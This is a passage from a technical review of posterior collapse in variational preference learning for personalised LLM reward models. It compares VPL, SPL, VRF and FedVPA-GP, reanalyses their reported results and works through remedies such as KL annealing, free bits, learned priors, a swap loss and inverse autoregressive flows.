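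By Kim and Kim's own criterion, VPL collapses at every tested β on UF-P-4 but not on UF-P-2, although they report in their conference slides that it collapses at every β. On UF-P-2, both models lose all their active units only at the smallest β, whereas too strong a penalty would cause collapse at the largest. Between the middle and the largest β, the share of active units drops from 88% to 14% in the 3B model but stays at 91% in the 8B model. In runs with no active units, the encoder's output may still have varied by less than Kim and Kim's threshold, though they describe it as fixed.

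The accuracy column matters more than the active units when choosing β. Tuning β until the number of active units looked acceptable would not have helped these users.

### Fewer comparisons, more active units

Kim and Kim name sparse preference data as one of the conditions for collapse, but their one direct test of context length had the opposite result. On UF-P-4 with the 3B model, they gave the encoder two to four comparisons instead of up to eight. VPL's active units rose from zero to 31%, while its accuracy (56.92%) stayed level with the single-reward model's (56.94%). SPL's accuracy fell to 58.12%, with 61% of its units active.

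The rise in active units may have little to do with users. An encoder that roughly averages its context produces more variable outputs when the context is shorter. With three independent comparisons instead of eight, the variance of the average is about 2.7 times as large, which could lift some dimensions over the threshold even if the encoder had learned nothing. This explanation is an inference, and measuring active units in an untrained encoder at both context lengths would test it.

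Short contexts make personalisation less accurate. With them, SPL's lead over the single-reward model shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2 (about two standard errors), and Kim and Kim report no spread between seeds for this test. The test provides no evidence that short contexts make VPL's encoder constant. It also doesn't show what happens with fewer users or fewer training comparisons, which "sparse" could mean too.

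### Pets with a larger model

Kim and Kim's low single-reward scores on Pets are close to the 63% that Poddar and colleagues found on contested pairs, and well below the 95% they found on all pairs. So Kim and Kim probably used the contested version, or something like it, although they describe the data as including the shared preferences. Poddar and colleagues say baselines score above 50% because the two groups supplied unequal numbers of labels.

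The evaluation set has 400 samples, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. VPL's drop from 99.67% with the 3B model to 75.33% with the 8B model is far too large to be chance, and so is its lead of about 4.5 standard errors over the 8B single-reward model.

All three seeds ended near 75%, with a standard deviation of 0.63 points, so the average is not a mix of successful and failed runs. A model could reach 75% by always being right for one group and guessing for the other, or by identifying the user in half of the cases and guessing in the rest. Separate accuracies for dog lovers and cat lovers would show which happened.

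### Attempts to repeat the original result

A student replication, *Personalizing RLHF with Variational Preference Learning*, reports in its abstract that VPL clearly beat the single-reward model at recovering varied reward functions. The abstract gives no figures and does not mention language data, so it has little bearing on UF-P.

*Personalization of Large Language Models for Diverse User Preferences* (Liu, 2025), a final-year project at the University of Hong Kong, is a much closer comparison. Liu trained VPL with GPT-2 on a helpfulness user and an honesty user, keeping only contested pairs. The size of z, the learning rate and the batch size match the original, and the eight context comparisons again come from a pool of 100. Liu's 30,896 training samples per user are exactly eight times 3,862. Adding the 423 test samples to 3,862 suggests about 4,300 distinct pairs, close to the original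 4,000.

Liu's single-reward model reached 47.3% accuracy. VPL averaged 57.4% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points, because two of the runs never rose above 50%. If those two ended at about the same accuracy, the average and standard deviation imply roughly 50% for them and 73% for the successful run, which is close to the original result. Other sets of runs with the same settings behaved similarly.

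The three runs are the clearest evidence that the failure lies in the optimisation, because they used the same data, model and objective and differed only in random seed. A good solution existed, but most runs didn't reach it. The KL term is an unlikely cause, because Liu recommends setting β to zero or a very small number. Agreed pairs can't be necessary for the failure either, since Liu had removed them.

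Poddar and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 2 points over three seeds on UF-P-2, so all of their GPT-2 runs must have worked. If each run had a one-in-three chance of success, all three would succeed about 4% of the time. An unreported difference in setup may have made their training more reliable, but three runs on each side are too few to be sure.

In the failed runs, Liu noticed that whenever one user's accuracy rose, the other's fell, and attributes this to conflicting gradients from the two users. A decoder that ignores z must also produce this pattern on contested pairs, because any ranking that suits one user better suits the other worse. Two standard methods for reconciling conflicting gradients did not help. On one of the failing seeds, Liu also tried an extra loss that rewards the encoder for giving different users different codes, but it moved the two groups of codes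 only slightly apart and did not help either.

Changing the sampling did work. Liu trains on users in sequence, drawing samples from users still to come, the current user and users already learned in the ratio 1:2:4. All six runs then succeeded, with an average accuracy of 73.4% and a standard deviation of 0.9 points. They needed a quarter of a pass through the data instead of two passes. The method requires the developer to know during training which samples belong to which user, or to which type of user if there are many.

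With only two users, however, these ratios give the same mixture in both phases. In the first phase, the first user is the current one and supplies two samples for every one from the second, who is still to come. In the second phase, the first user has already been learned and supplies four samples for every two from the second. The first user always provides two thirds of the data, so the benefit may come from this imbalance and not from the sequence.

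An imbalance could plausibly help by letting the decoder learn a feature before learning how it depends on z, though nobody has tested this. When two users give opposite labels equally often and z is uninformative, the gradients for any feature of the text on which they disagree cancel out. The decoder then has to learn the feature and its dependence on z at the same time. With a 2:1 mixture, it can first learn the majority's preference from the text alone, and z only has to reverse that preference for the other user. A run with a fixed 2:1 mixture and no phases would show whether the imbalance alone is enough. Kim and Kim's agreed pairs would not help in the same way, because the decoder can learn from them only what the types have in common, not the features that divide them.

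## Changing the KL term, the prior and the decoder's input

Liu's fix changed only the order and proportions of users' data during training. Other remedies keep the encoder's Gaussian output but change the penalty on z, the prior, how the encoder is trained, or what information reaches the decoder. Most come from work on autoencoders, and few have had a controlled test on preference data. Calculations with the two-type example and the minimal model are again inferences, not published results.

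### Lowering β

Lowering β addresses only one cause of collapse, a KL penalty that outweighs the gain in prediction. Kim and Kim's KL weights were already too small for this penalty to explain their failed runs. Poddar and colleagues succeeded on UF-P with β = 0, but removing the KL term undermines the other uses of z.

With β at zero, the users' codes no longer have to stay close to the prior. The encoder might, for example, place dog lovers near +10 and cat lovers near −10 on one dimension. VPL trains its policy on values of z drawn from the prior, and a draw from a standard normal distribution practically never lies beyond ±5. The policy would then learn from the decoder's scores for values of z that correspond to no user and were absent from the decoder's training. A developer can avoid this by drawing z from the posteriors of training users instead. Koo and colleagues similarly train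 a policy on each client's average z.

The spread of the posterior also stops measuring uncertainty about the user. Suppose there are two equally common types with r = 0.9, and a user has answered one contested question. The user has a 90% chance of belonging to the type that the answer suggests, so the next contested answer will match the first with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the samples of z reflected this uncertainty, with 90% indicating one type and 10% the other, the expected loss on the next answer would be 0.64 nats. The loss would be lower, at 0.47 nats, if the encoder always returned the same point and the decoder predicted 82% there.

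At β = 0 nothing offsets this difference, so training favours a spread s of zero. The predicted probability can still be correct, but s no longer shows how much information the model has about the user. VPL's method for choosing questions relies on s, as does the proposal that a model should decline to answer when its uncertainty about the user is high. A β of a few millionths is hardly better than zero for either purpose.

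### Raising β gradually

Annealing changes the path to the final weight. Training starts at β = 0 and raises the weight over T steps, for instance as

β at step t = β_max · min(1, t/T).

A cyclical schedule repeats the rise in the KL weight several times. The aim is for the encoder and decoder to start using z before the KL penalty takes full effect. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, anneal two weights in this way while fitting a simplified model of an environment, so that training ends at the ordinary ELBO.

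In the minimal model with r = 0.9 and every pair contested, the limit on β for a context of one comparison is 0.41. Near the collapsed point, the use of z grows at a rate of about 0.22 when β is zero and 0.046 when β is 0.3, so annealing β from zero would make the escape almost five times as fast. At a final weight of three millionths, annealing would make no noticeable difference. If the final weight is above the limit, z falls out of use again once β has risen, given enough training.

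In VPL's robot tasks, β cycled between 0 and 1, and those runs succeeded. With a single target, collapse is optimal at β = 1, so the low phases of the cycle may have mattered. The algorithm for these tasks also predicts a set of choices from one sample of z. If the code sums their losses, this raises the β at which collapse becomes optimal. No published comparison with a constant β distinguishes these explanations. The cycle's length must also fit the length of the run, which it did not in Kim and Kim's UF-P experiments.

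### Free bits and a minimum KL

Free bits, a method of Kingma and colleagues, exempts a small amount of KL from the penalty. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) gives the modified KL term as

Σₖ max(KLₖ, λ),

where KLₖ is the divergence of dimension k and λ is the allowance. Below λ the term is constant and has no gradient, so the encoder can put a little information into each dimension without a penalty.

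Even a small allowance adds up over many dimensions. With λ = 0.01 and 1,024 dimensions, an encoder could stay within the allowance by using means of +0.14 and −0.14 for the two types in every dimension, with a standard deviation of 1. Across all the dimensions, this would put the types about 4.5 standard deviations on either side of zero, so a sample would almost never indicate the wrong type. But samples from the prior would again fail to resemble users, because they rarely lie that far from zero in the direction that separates the types.

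The paper does not use free bits in its own model. It argues that the method suits an ordinary variational autoencoder because z is the decoder's only source of information about the output, so keeping dimensions active improves the reconstruction. VPL's decoder also has the text of both responses. In a reward model, free bits removes a reason for the encoder to drop information about the user but adds no reason to include it. For example, an encoder can use up the whole KL allowance by giving every user the same mean of √(2λ).

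Another approach is to choose the prior and the permitted posteriors so that they can never coincide. Fixing the posterior variance at s² = 0.1, with a standard normal prior, is a simple way to do this. The KL term is then at least ½(0.1 − log 0.1 − 1) = 0.70 nats per dimension, whether or not z carries information. Means of ±μ for the two types add μ²/2 to this. But because there is less noise, they convey about μ²/(2s²) nats about the type when μ is small. The limit on β with one target therefore rises to

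κ(2r − 1)² / s².

In the example, that is 1.6 instead of 0.16, so using z improves the objective even at β = 1. This does not contradict the earlier proof that collapse is optimal at β = 1, which assumes that the KL term can reach zero.

Less noise also speeds up the escape from the collapsed point. In the minimal model with β near zero, reducing s² from 1 to 0.1 makes the use of z grow about seven times as fast at r = 0.6, and 1.4 times as fast at r = 0.9. Ballou and colleagues list an insufficiently constrained variance among the known causes of collapse. But a minimum KL doesn't guarantee an informative z, because an encoder that gives every user a mean of zero and the fixed variance meets the minimum exactly.

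### More training for the encoder

If the encoder lags behind the decoder, a developer can update the encoder several times before each decoder update. This kept z in use in the autoencoder that He and colleagues trained. The method needs no change to the objective or the prior, but it takes more computation.

In the minimal model, making ten encoder updates per decoder update has the same effect near the collapsed point as multiplying the encoder's learning rate by ten. Measured in decoder updates, z comes into use about 9.5 times as fast at r = 0.6 and four times as fast at r = 0.9. The total number of updates does not fall, so the method saves time only if encoder updates take little compute. They can in VPL, because a program can store the context embeddings, which are frozen, and also the target embeddings while the decoder is fixed. Raising the encoder's learning rate is a first test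 that takes even less compute. *VISTA* also holds the decoder fixed, but it adjusts each user's mean directly, for 100 steps.

Resampling the context addresses a different problem, in which the encoder learns to recognise particular sets of comparisons instead of what the comparisons have in common. With Poddar and colleagues' resampling, even a survey of 16 pairs gives 12,870 different contexts of eight pairs, and a survey of 100 gives about 186 billion. They give no figures for training without resampling. Liu's data also had about eight samples for every distinct pair, and two runs in three still failed.

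Drawing a new context for each target in every epoch avoids copying the targets, which makes epochs longer and memorisation easier.

### A prior that follows the users

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, draw new contexts in this way and replace the standard normal prior with a learned one. Their method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), builds each user's reward from K shared reward functions φ₁ to φ_K:

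r(x, y) for user u = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y).

The weights are positive, sum to 1 and differ between users. The model obtains them as follows.

1. The encoder turns each context comparison into a Gaussian with its own mean and variance.
2. It multiplies these Gaussians to obtain one distribution for the user. Comparisons with a small variance count for more, and each additional comparison makes the result narrower.
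3. Each shared reward function has a learned Gaussian of its own, called a preference basis, in the same space. The model measures the distance from the user's distribution to every basis, taking both means and standard deviations into account.
4. A softmax turns the distances into weights, so the nearest bases count most.

The prior is an equally weighted mixture of the K bases. If a user's distribution is identical to one of the bases, its KL term is at most log K, or 2.1 nats for eight bases, however far that basis is from zero. A separate loss pushes the bases apart. Samples from this prior should also resemble users more closely than those from a standard normal distribution, because training moves the bases and the users towards each other.

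VRF differs from VPL in other ways that are relevant to collapse. The scores depend on the mean and spread of the user's distribution, not on a random sample from it, so sampling noise can't cause the decoder to ignore z. The weights also act directly on differences between responses. Collapse is still possible if the encoder gives everyone the same weights or if all K reward functions learn the same ranking. The separation loss doesn't prevent the second failure, because it separates only the bases, not the reward functions.

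Lee and colleagues cite Kim and Kim for collapse in VPL but do not measure it in either method. They do not report the number of active units or any test with another user's z. They instead report accuracy on held-out comparisons. The PersonalLLM dataset has simulated users whose tastes are weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models. TL;DR has human judgements of summaries, and PRISM has ratings that people gave to chatbot responses. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over users seen and not seen in training, for the most diverse version of PersonalLLM and for TL;DR with 150 training comparisons per seen user.

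| Model | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| VRF without the KL term | 93.3 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| VRF with a standard normal prior | 91.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 |
| VRF without the separation loss | 91.7 | 61.2 | 58.2 |

VPL did worse than the single-reward model on all three data sets. Collapse alone doesn't explain this, since a collapsed model should do about as well as a single-reward model. VPL may have fitted noise in the contexts or trained poorly in some other way.

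Replacing the learned prior with a standard normal one lowered VRF's accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points. On PersonalLLM and PRISM, it was worse than having no KL term. One likely reason is that VRF's weights depend on distances to the bases, and a standard normal prior pulls users towards zero wherever the bases are. This reason is specific to VRF, so the result doesn't show that a mixture prior would help VPL. On TL;DR, each of the three reduced versions is within 0.3 points of the single-reward model, so the gain there seems to depend on all the parts together. However, the full model's accuracy there has a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five seeds, which is about half of its lead.

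Lee and colleagues also tested β at 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The best value was 0.001 on all three data sets. A small penalty can evidently help when the prior fits the users, which is a reason not to set β to zero by default.

### Withholding part of the decoder's input

The decoder in a text autoencoder can predict well without z. Word dropout addresses this by hiding a random share of the preceding words from the decoder, which then has to get more of its information from z.

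A reward model needs a different version. Hiding both responses would make z useless, because knowing that someone loves dogs doesn't help if the model can't tell which response is about dogs. It makes more sense to hide the part of the score that all users share. Suppose the score is

r(x, y, z) = b · r₀(x, y) + u(x, y, z),

where r₀ is the shared score, u is the user-specific score, and b is 0 on a random share of training steps and 1 on the rest. When b is 0, only u can predict the choice, and it still has access to the responses. But this doesn't force the model to use z. If u is a flexible network, it can learn the shared preferences from the text and ignore z, just as r₀ did.

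### FedVPA-GP

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* combines a form of this dropout with a learned prior, a cap on the posterior variance and a loss that separates users. Koo and colleagues trained this system, FedVPA-GP, on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They divided the data by topic among 10, 50 or 100 clients.

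Training runs for 50 rounds.

1. The server sends the current encoder and decoder to five or ten clients, together with the mean and variance of z for each client in the previous round.
2. Each client trains for 30 steps on its own comparisons. The weights of the base language model stay frozen.
3. The client returns its updated networks and its own mean and variance of z, but not its comparisons.
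4. The server averages the networks for the next round.

The resulting selector predicts which of two responses a client would choose. The server uses it to label pairs of generated responses, then trains a policy on the labelled pairs. The policy takes z as an additional input.

#### The prior and the separation loss

A client's prior is a mixture of the other participants' posteriors:

p(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ N(z; μⱼ, σⱼ²).

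Each client learns its own weights wⱼ with the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise to a learnable score for each peer and then applies a softmax. This approximates a random choice of one peer but still lets gradients through, so the client can give more weight to peers whose posteriors resemble its own.

This prior changes the argument about when collapse is optimal. If a client's posterior coincides with that of a peer with weight w, the KL term is at most −log w, so when w is close to 1 the client could encode its type and keep the KL term near zero. The earlier proof for one target doesn't apply here because it requires a prior that is the same for everyone. Collapse is still possible, though, because if every posterior is a standard normal distribution, the mixture is one too, and the KL term is zero.

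The separation loss uses two learned vectors, called prototypes. After each round, the server sorts the clients' means into two clusters of equal size and assigns a prototype to each cluster. The client then adds to its loss

‖z − p‖² + 0.1 · ‖PPᵀ − I‖²,

where p is its assigned prototype and P is the matrix of both. The first term pulls z towards p, and the second keeps the prototypes at right angles and of length 1. The setting is strong. With 32 dimensions and a posterior variance of 1, noise alone contributes 32 to the first term, whereas the prediction loss starts at about 0.7.

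Koo and colleagues' plots show the helpfulness and harmlessness clients in clearly separate groups. A loss this strong will produce two groups whatever the data, so only the match between the groups and the clients' types is informative. Even that match may only reflect differences in the texts, because the two types of client hold different conversations. A similar loss did not fix Liu's failing run.

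#### The variance cap and the dropout

Koo and colleagues cap the encoder's log-variance at a fixed value so that the encoder can't match the prior simply by increasing its noise. Capping the variance below 1 would enforce a minimum KL with a standard normal prior, as in the calculation above, but not with the mixture prior, because the peers' variances can be just as small. The paper's list of settings doesn't include the cap's value.

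When the base model was Qwen-2 0.5B, Koo and colleagues randomly dropped its scores for the two options during training, with a probability of 0.5, to counter the weak gradient through z that they describe. They did not use this dropout with Gemma-2B.

#### What preferences can z express?

For a given z, the selector adds the same correction, g, to the log-odds of choosing option A for every pair of responses. It therefore cannot fit some simple combinations of users, such as a dog lover and a cat lover. Let b₁ be the base model's log-odds for option A when A is the dog sentence and B is the cat sentence, and let b₂ be its log-odds for A when the sentences are swapped. The dog lover should choose the dog sentence in both orders, which requires b₁ + g > 0 and b₂ + g < 0, so b₁ > b₂. The cat lover, with a different correction g′, requires b₁ + g′ < 0 and b₂ + g′ > 0, so b₁ < b₂. No base model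 can satisfy both conditions. As written, z can represent a leaning towards the first or second position, but not a disagreement about the responses themselves. Adding a term such as z · W(h_A − h_B), where h_A and h_B are the responses' embeddings and W is a learned matrix, would remove this restriction.

It also limits what the dropout can achieve. When the base scores are missing, the selector's only information about the responses is in z. The published algorithm computes z from the same labelled pair whose choice the selector predicts, using the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Both embeddings come from a single text in which response A precedes response B, so they probably differ systematically by position. If they do, the sign of the difference shows which option the user chose, and z can pass that label to the correction. The dropout would then train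 z to carry the label instead of the client's preferences. This is an inference from the written algorithm, and encoding z from other comparisons by the same client would test it.

#### The results

Koo and colleagues compare FedVPA-GP with three other systems. FedDPO and FedBiscuit have no user variable, while FedVPL is VPL in the federated setting, with a standard normal prior and no separation loss. GPT-4o or a smaller version of it judged each policy's responses against those of the untuned model. The table gives each policy's win rate, as a percentage, for helpfulness and then for harmlessness.

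| Model, clients | FedDPO | FedBiscuit | FedVPL | FedVPA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 10 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 48.9 / 75.1 | 62.2 / 84.6 | 66.5 / 89.2 |
| Qwen-2, 50 | 43.1 / 69.2 | 44.2 / 71.5 | 54.2 / 78.1 | 58.3 / 84.1 |
| Qwen-2, 100 | 41.5 / 67.2 | 42.3 / 69.4 | 53.1 / 77.3 | 55.2 / 82.3 |
| Gemma, 10 | 52.3 / 83.1 | 51.7 / 82.5 | 66.8 / 89.2 | 73.2 / 96.3 |
| Gemma, 50 | 44.2 / 78.5 | 46.2 / 78.1 | 56.4 / 84.3 | 64.5 / 95.1 |
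| Gemma, 100 | 41.2 / 75.3 | 43.4 / 76.1 | 53.3 / 80.4 | 60.2 / 92.5 |

FedVPA-GP beat FedVPL in all twelve comparisons, by 2 to 8 points for helpfulness and 5 to 12 for harmlessness. But FedVPL, which has collapsed according to the paper, also beat the better of the other two systems by 10 to 14 points for helpfulness. A model that ignores its users should not gain an advantage from personalisation. Either FedVPL had not collapsed in the sense used here, or the win rates reflect other differences between the systems.

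The way the judge compared responses makes the second explanation plausible. The printed prompt tells the judge to pick the response that is "more helpful and harmless" and doesn't mention any particular client's preference. Each evaluation used at most 30 samples, so a win rate of 66% has a standard error of about 9 points. The published rates must be averages over several evaluations, because 30 samples can't produce figures such as 66.45%, but the paper doesn't give the number of evaluations.

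If the learned prior mainly compensates for scarce data, its advantage should grow as more clients share the data. Its lead over FedVPL in harmlessness does grow with Gemma, from 7 points to 12, but its lead in helpfulness with Qwen-2 halves, from 4.2 points to 2.1.

Another experiment trained on ten clients and tested on both those clients and ten new ones. On the new clients, FedVPL fell from 56.2% to 49.3% for helpfulness and from 83.8% to 75.2% for harmlessness. FedVPA-GP fell only from 65.3% to 63.2% and from 94.3% to 91.2%, which supports the claim that it generalises better. FedVPL's drop is also hard to reconcile with full collapse, because a fully collapsed model should treat new and old clients alike.

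Koo and colleagues also varied the mix of ten clients, from eight helpfulness clients and two harmlessness clients to the reverse. FedVPA-GP won between 64.9% and 68.3% of comparisons for helpfulness and between 87.1% and 90.3% for harmlessness. With two clusters of equal size, an 8:2 split puts at least three of the eight majority clients in the minority's cluster. Since the win rates barely changed, assigning clients to the correct prototype may have little effect on them. The test did not include FedVPL.

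The ablation study adds the separation loss and the learned prior to FedVPL one at a time. According to the paper, the separation loss improves both win rates, the prior stabilises training, and the combination does best. The results appear only in a chart without printed values. The study doesn't test the variance cap or the dropout separately. Gemma's larger gains came without the dropout, so the dropout can't be necessary in general.

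The additions add little overhead. They introduce about 0.9 million trainable parameters and 256 bytes of extra data per client per round, and each round takes 1.18 times as long as with FedDPO.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost or weakness | Evidence on preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower β, or β = 0 | KL penalty outweighs the gain in prediction | Prior samples and posterior spread lose their meaning | VPL succeeded at β = 0 in one study, and failed at tiny β in another |
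| Annealing | KL penalty too strong early in training | No help if the final β is too high | Part of VPL's successful robot runs, with no comparison |
| Free bits | KL penalty removes weak signals | Encoder can use the allowance without encoding the user | No test in the VPL, VRF or FedVPA-GP papers |
| Minimum KL or variance cap | Noise hides the signal in z | Fixed KL cost, and no guarantee of information | Cap included in FedVPA-GP but not tested separately |
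| Learned mixture prior | Standard prior pulls different users together | Prior can collapse along with the posteriors | Gains of 1.6 to 3.6 points within VRF |
| Extra encoder updates | Encoder lags behind the decoder | More computation | No test in the VPL, VRF or FedVPA-GP papers |
| Resampled contexts | Encoder learns particular contexts by heart | Longer epochs and more memorisation if targets are copied | Essential according to Poddar and colleagues, who give no figures |
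| Separation loss on users | Posteriors of different users overlap | May separate users by topic, and decoder may still ignore z | Higher win rates in FedVPA-GP, no effect in Liu's test |
| Dropping the shared score | Decoder predicts well without z | Needs a user-specific score that depends on the responses | Included in FedVPA-GP for Qwen-2 but not tested separately |

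## Guiding the encoder with swapped users and reshaping the posterior with a flow

Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) changes three parts of VPL. An extra loss trains the encoder to respond to a user's choices, a normalising flow replaces the Gaussian posterior with a more flexible one, and z multiplies the text's features in the decoder instead of being an additional input. Kim and Kim built the method around the swapped user, an invented person who makes the opposite choice to the real user in every comparison. When VPL worked on Pets, the swapped user's posterior mean was roughly the real user's with the sign reversed, and SPL trains the encoder towards this pattern. The worked examples and most of the objections below are inferences, not published results.

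### The swap loss

The encoder processes each user's context comparisons twice with the same weights, once as the user made them and once with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The original comparisons give a mean μ and a log-variance ℓ = log s², and the swapped ones give μ_swap and ℓ_swap. Reversing every choice should reverse what z encodes about the user's preferences, but the uncertainty should stay the same because the amount of evidence hasn't changed.

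The loss measures both properties with the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(a, b) = a·b / [(‖a‖ + τ)(‖b‖ + τ)],

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For one user, the swap loss is

L_swap = ½[1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)] + η · ½[1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)].

The first part is smallest when the two means point in opposite directions, and the second is smallest when the two log-variances point in the same direction. The training loss is the sum of the other losses and λ times the average of L_swap over users. Kim and Kim use η = 0.1 and λ = 0.00001.

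For example, a user might have μ = (0.8, −0.6) and s = (0.6, 0.8), so that ℓ is about (−1.02, −0.45). Suppose the swapped comparisons give μ_swap = (0.6, −0.8) and ℓ_swap = (−0.45, −1.02). Both means have length 1, so their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the first part of the loss is 0.98. The log-variances have a cosine of 0.73, which adds 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.013, for a total of 0.993. If training moves μ_swap to (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine of the means becomes −0.96 and the loss drops to 0.033.

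The loss depends only on the directions of the two means, so their lengths can differ. With μ = (0.8, −0.6) and μ_swap = (−2.4, 1.8), the first part is zero even though the means are far from mirror images. The means can also be too short to stand out from the noise. Means of (0.0008, −0.0006) and (−0.0008, 0.0006) are perfectly opposed, but with s near 1, a sample of z would contain practically no trace of them. The gradient of the cosine is perpendicular to μ, so it turns the mean without lengthening it. *VISTA*, which also uses the swap loss, adds free bits to the part of the KL term that involves the mean. This lets the means grow a little without a penalty but doesn't make them grow.

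An encoder that completely ignores the choices has μ = μ_swap, so the cosine between them is at its maximum, where its gradient is zero. The loss is therefore more likely to help if it is applied from the start of training than if it is added after the model has collapsed.

With λ = 0.00001, the swap loss can change the objective by at most about 0.000011, far less than any noticeable improvement in prediction would. It can influence training mainly where the likelihood provides almost no gradient, perhaps because AdamW rescales small gradients. The same may be true of the KL penalty.

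The method also requires every choice to have an opposite, so it applies to comparisons between two responses but not to questions with three answers. *VISTA* builds its swapped users by reversing answers to questions with two options.

### Real users can still share one code

The main objection to the swap loss is that it compares each user only with an invented opposite, so an encoder can minimise it without telling real users apart. Suppose the encoder gives every real user the mean v = (0.8, −0.6), every swapped user −v, and everyone the same variances. The loss is then practically zero. It is equally low if helpfulness users get (0.8, −0.6), honesty users get (0.6, 0.8), and their swapped versions get the opposite means, so the loss does not favour the encoder that separates the two types.

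An encoder could easily learn the uninformative solution. If the context contains a pair on which all real users agree, such as birds and rabbits in Pets, the encoder only has to check whether the user made the shared choice.

The objection does not apply when there are two types of user and the context contains only pairs on which they disagree, as in UF-P-2, which Poddar and colleagues filtered this way. If both types answer the same survey, swapping a helpfulness user's choices gives exactly the answers of an honesty user. The encoder can't give every real user the code v and every swapped user the code −v, because the same answers would then need two different codes. The swap loss therefore pushes the two types apart.

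Even a few agreed pairs remove this guarantee. If nine of the 16 survey pairs are contested, which is close to the 55% estimated for Kim and Kim's UF-P-2, only nine of the 12,870 possible contexts of eight pairs contain only contested pairs. In every other context, the swapped user makes at least one choice that no real user would make. With four types, the swapped version of one type generally matches none of the others.

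Only the prediction loss can separate real users in these cases, because distinct codes let the decoder predict each type's choice on contested pairs. The swap loss may still help indirectly by making z depend on the user's choices early in training, so that the decoder can learn to use z before the likelihood has had much effect on the encoder.

SPL never trains the decoder to predict the swapped user's choices. If it did, every pair would have opposite labels for a user and their swapped version, so a decoder that ignored z could do no better than chance. But the model could solve this task too with just two values of z, v and −v, to indicate whether to reverse the preferences that everyone shares. The task would therefore force the decoder to use z, but not to distinguish real users.

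### Inverse autoregressive flow

VPL's posterior is a Gaussian with a separate variance for each dimension, so it has a single peak and no correlations between dimensions. A normalising flow turns this into a more complex distribution by passing each sample z₀ through a chain of invertible transformations, which ends at z_K. The KL term needs the density of the final sample, which is

log q(z_K | C) = log q(z₀ | C) − Σₖ log |det(∂zₖ/∂zₖ₋₁)|.

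The Jacobian matrix, ∂zₖ/∂zₖ₋₁, contains the derivative of every output of step k with respect to every input. Its determinant measures how much the step stretches the volume around the sample. A step that doubles the volume halves the density.

For a general transformation of 1,024 dimensions, one determinant takes on the order of a billion operations. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, avoid this cost by restricting what each step can do. Their inverse autoregressive flow (IAF) shifts and scales every element of z:

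zₖ = mₖ(zₖ₋₁, c) + tₖ(zₖ₋₁, c) ⊙ zₖ₋₁,

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. A neural network computes the shift mₖ and the positive scale tₖ from the previous z and from c, an extra output of the encoder. Element i of the shift and scale may depend only on elements 1 to i − 1 of zₖ₋₁. The Jacobian then has zeros above its diagonal and the scales on it, so its determinant is simply the product of the scales. The program only has to add up 1,024 logarithms per step. The restriction doesn't apply to c, all of which can influence every element.

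The word "inverse" refers to the direction of the calculation. An ordinary autoregressive model generates its elements one at a time, because each depends on those before it. In IAF, all of zₖ₋₁ is known when a step begins, so the network can compute all the shifts and scales at once.

Kingma and colleagues give several details that matter in practice. They use a masked network, in which fixed zeros in the weight matrices stop an output from depending on later elements. They reverse the order of the elements after each step, so that those with the fewest inputs in one step have the most in the next. For numerical stability, they also recommend a gated version,

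t = σ(u), zₖ = t ⊙ zₖ₋₁ + (1 − t) ⊙ m,

where the network outputs m and u without any restriction on their values. If u starts at about 1 or 2, t starts at about 0.73 or 0.88, and each step initially changes z only a little.

In their tests on images of handwritten digits, the average ELBO rose from −84.1 nats with a Gaussian posterior to −80.8 with eight flow steps, and the estimated log-likelihood rose from −81.1 to −79.1. A more flexible posterior thus improved both the model and the tightness of the bound, but it didn't solve collapse. On natural images, Kingma and colleagues found that training often got stuck with the posterior close to the prior, where the encoder's gradients contained little signal and much noise. They added free bits to prevent this.

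### The preferential flow

The swap loss acts on the Gaussian at the start of the flow, but an ordinary IAF can destroy the mirror pattern that it creates. Kim and Kim therefore split c before passing it to the flow. The encoder's second pass gives c_swap, and the program computes

c_d = ½(c − c_swap) and c_s = ½(c + c_swap).

Exchanging the user's choices swaps c and c_swap, which reverses the sign of c_d and leaves c_s unchanged. In the preferential flow, which they call P-IAF, the shift receives only c_d and the scale receives only c_s:

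zₖ = mₖ(zₖ₋₁, c_d) + tₖ(zₖ₋₁, c_s) ⊙ zₖ₋₁.

The following example carries one sample through a single step in two dimensions. The user from the earlier example has μ = (0.8, −0.6) and s = (0.6, 0.8). With noise ε = (−0.5, −0.5), the starting sample is z₀ = (0.5, −1.0). Let c = (0.9, 0.5) and c_swap = (−0.3, 0.7), so that c_d = (0.6, −0.1) and c_s = (0.3, 0.6). Simple formulas take the place of the neural networks, with subscripts for the elements of each vector and z₀,₁ = 0.5 for the first element of z₀:

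- shift: m₁ = c_d,₁ = 0.6 and m₂ = c_d,₂ + 0.5 · z₀,₁ = 0.15;
- scale: t₁ = exp(c_s,₁) = 1.35 and t₂ = exp(c_s,₂ · z₀,₁²) = 1.16.

The result is

z₁ = (0.6 + 1.35 × 0.5, 0.15 − 1.16 × 1.0) = (1.27, −1.01).

The logarithms of the scales are 0.3 and 0.15, so the log-density falls by 0.45.

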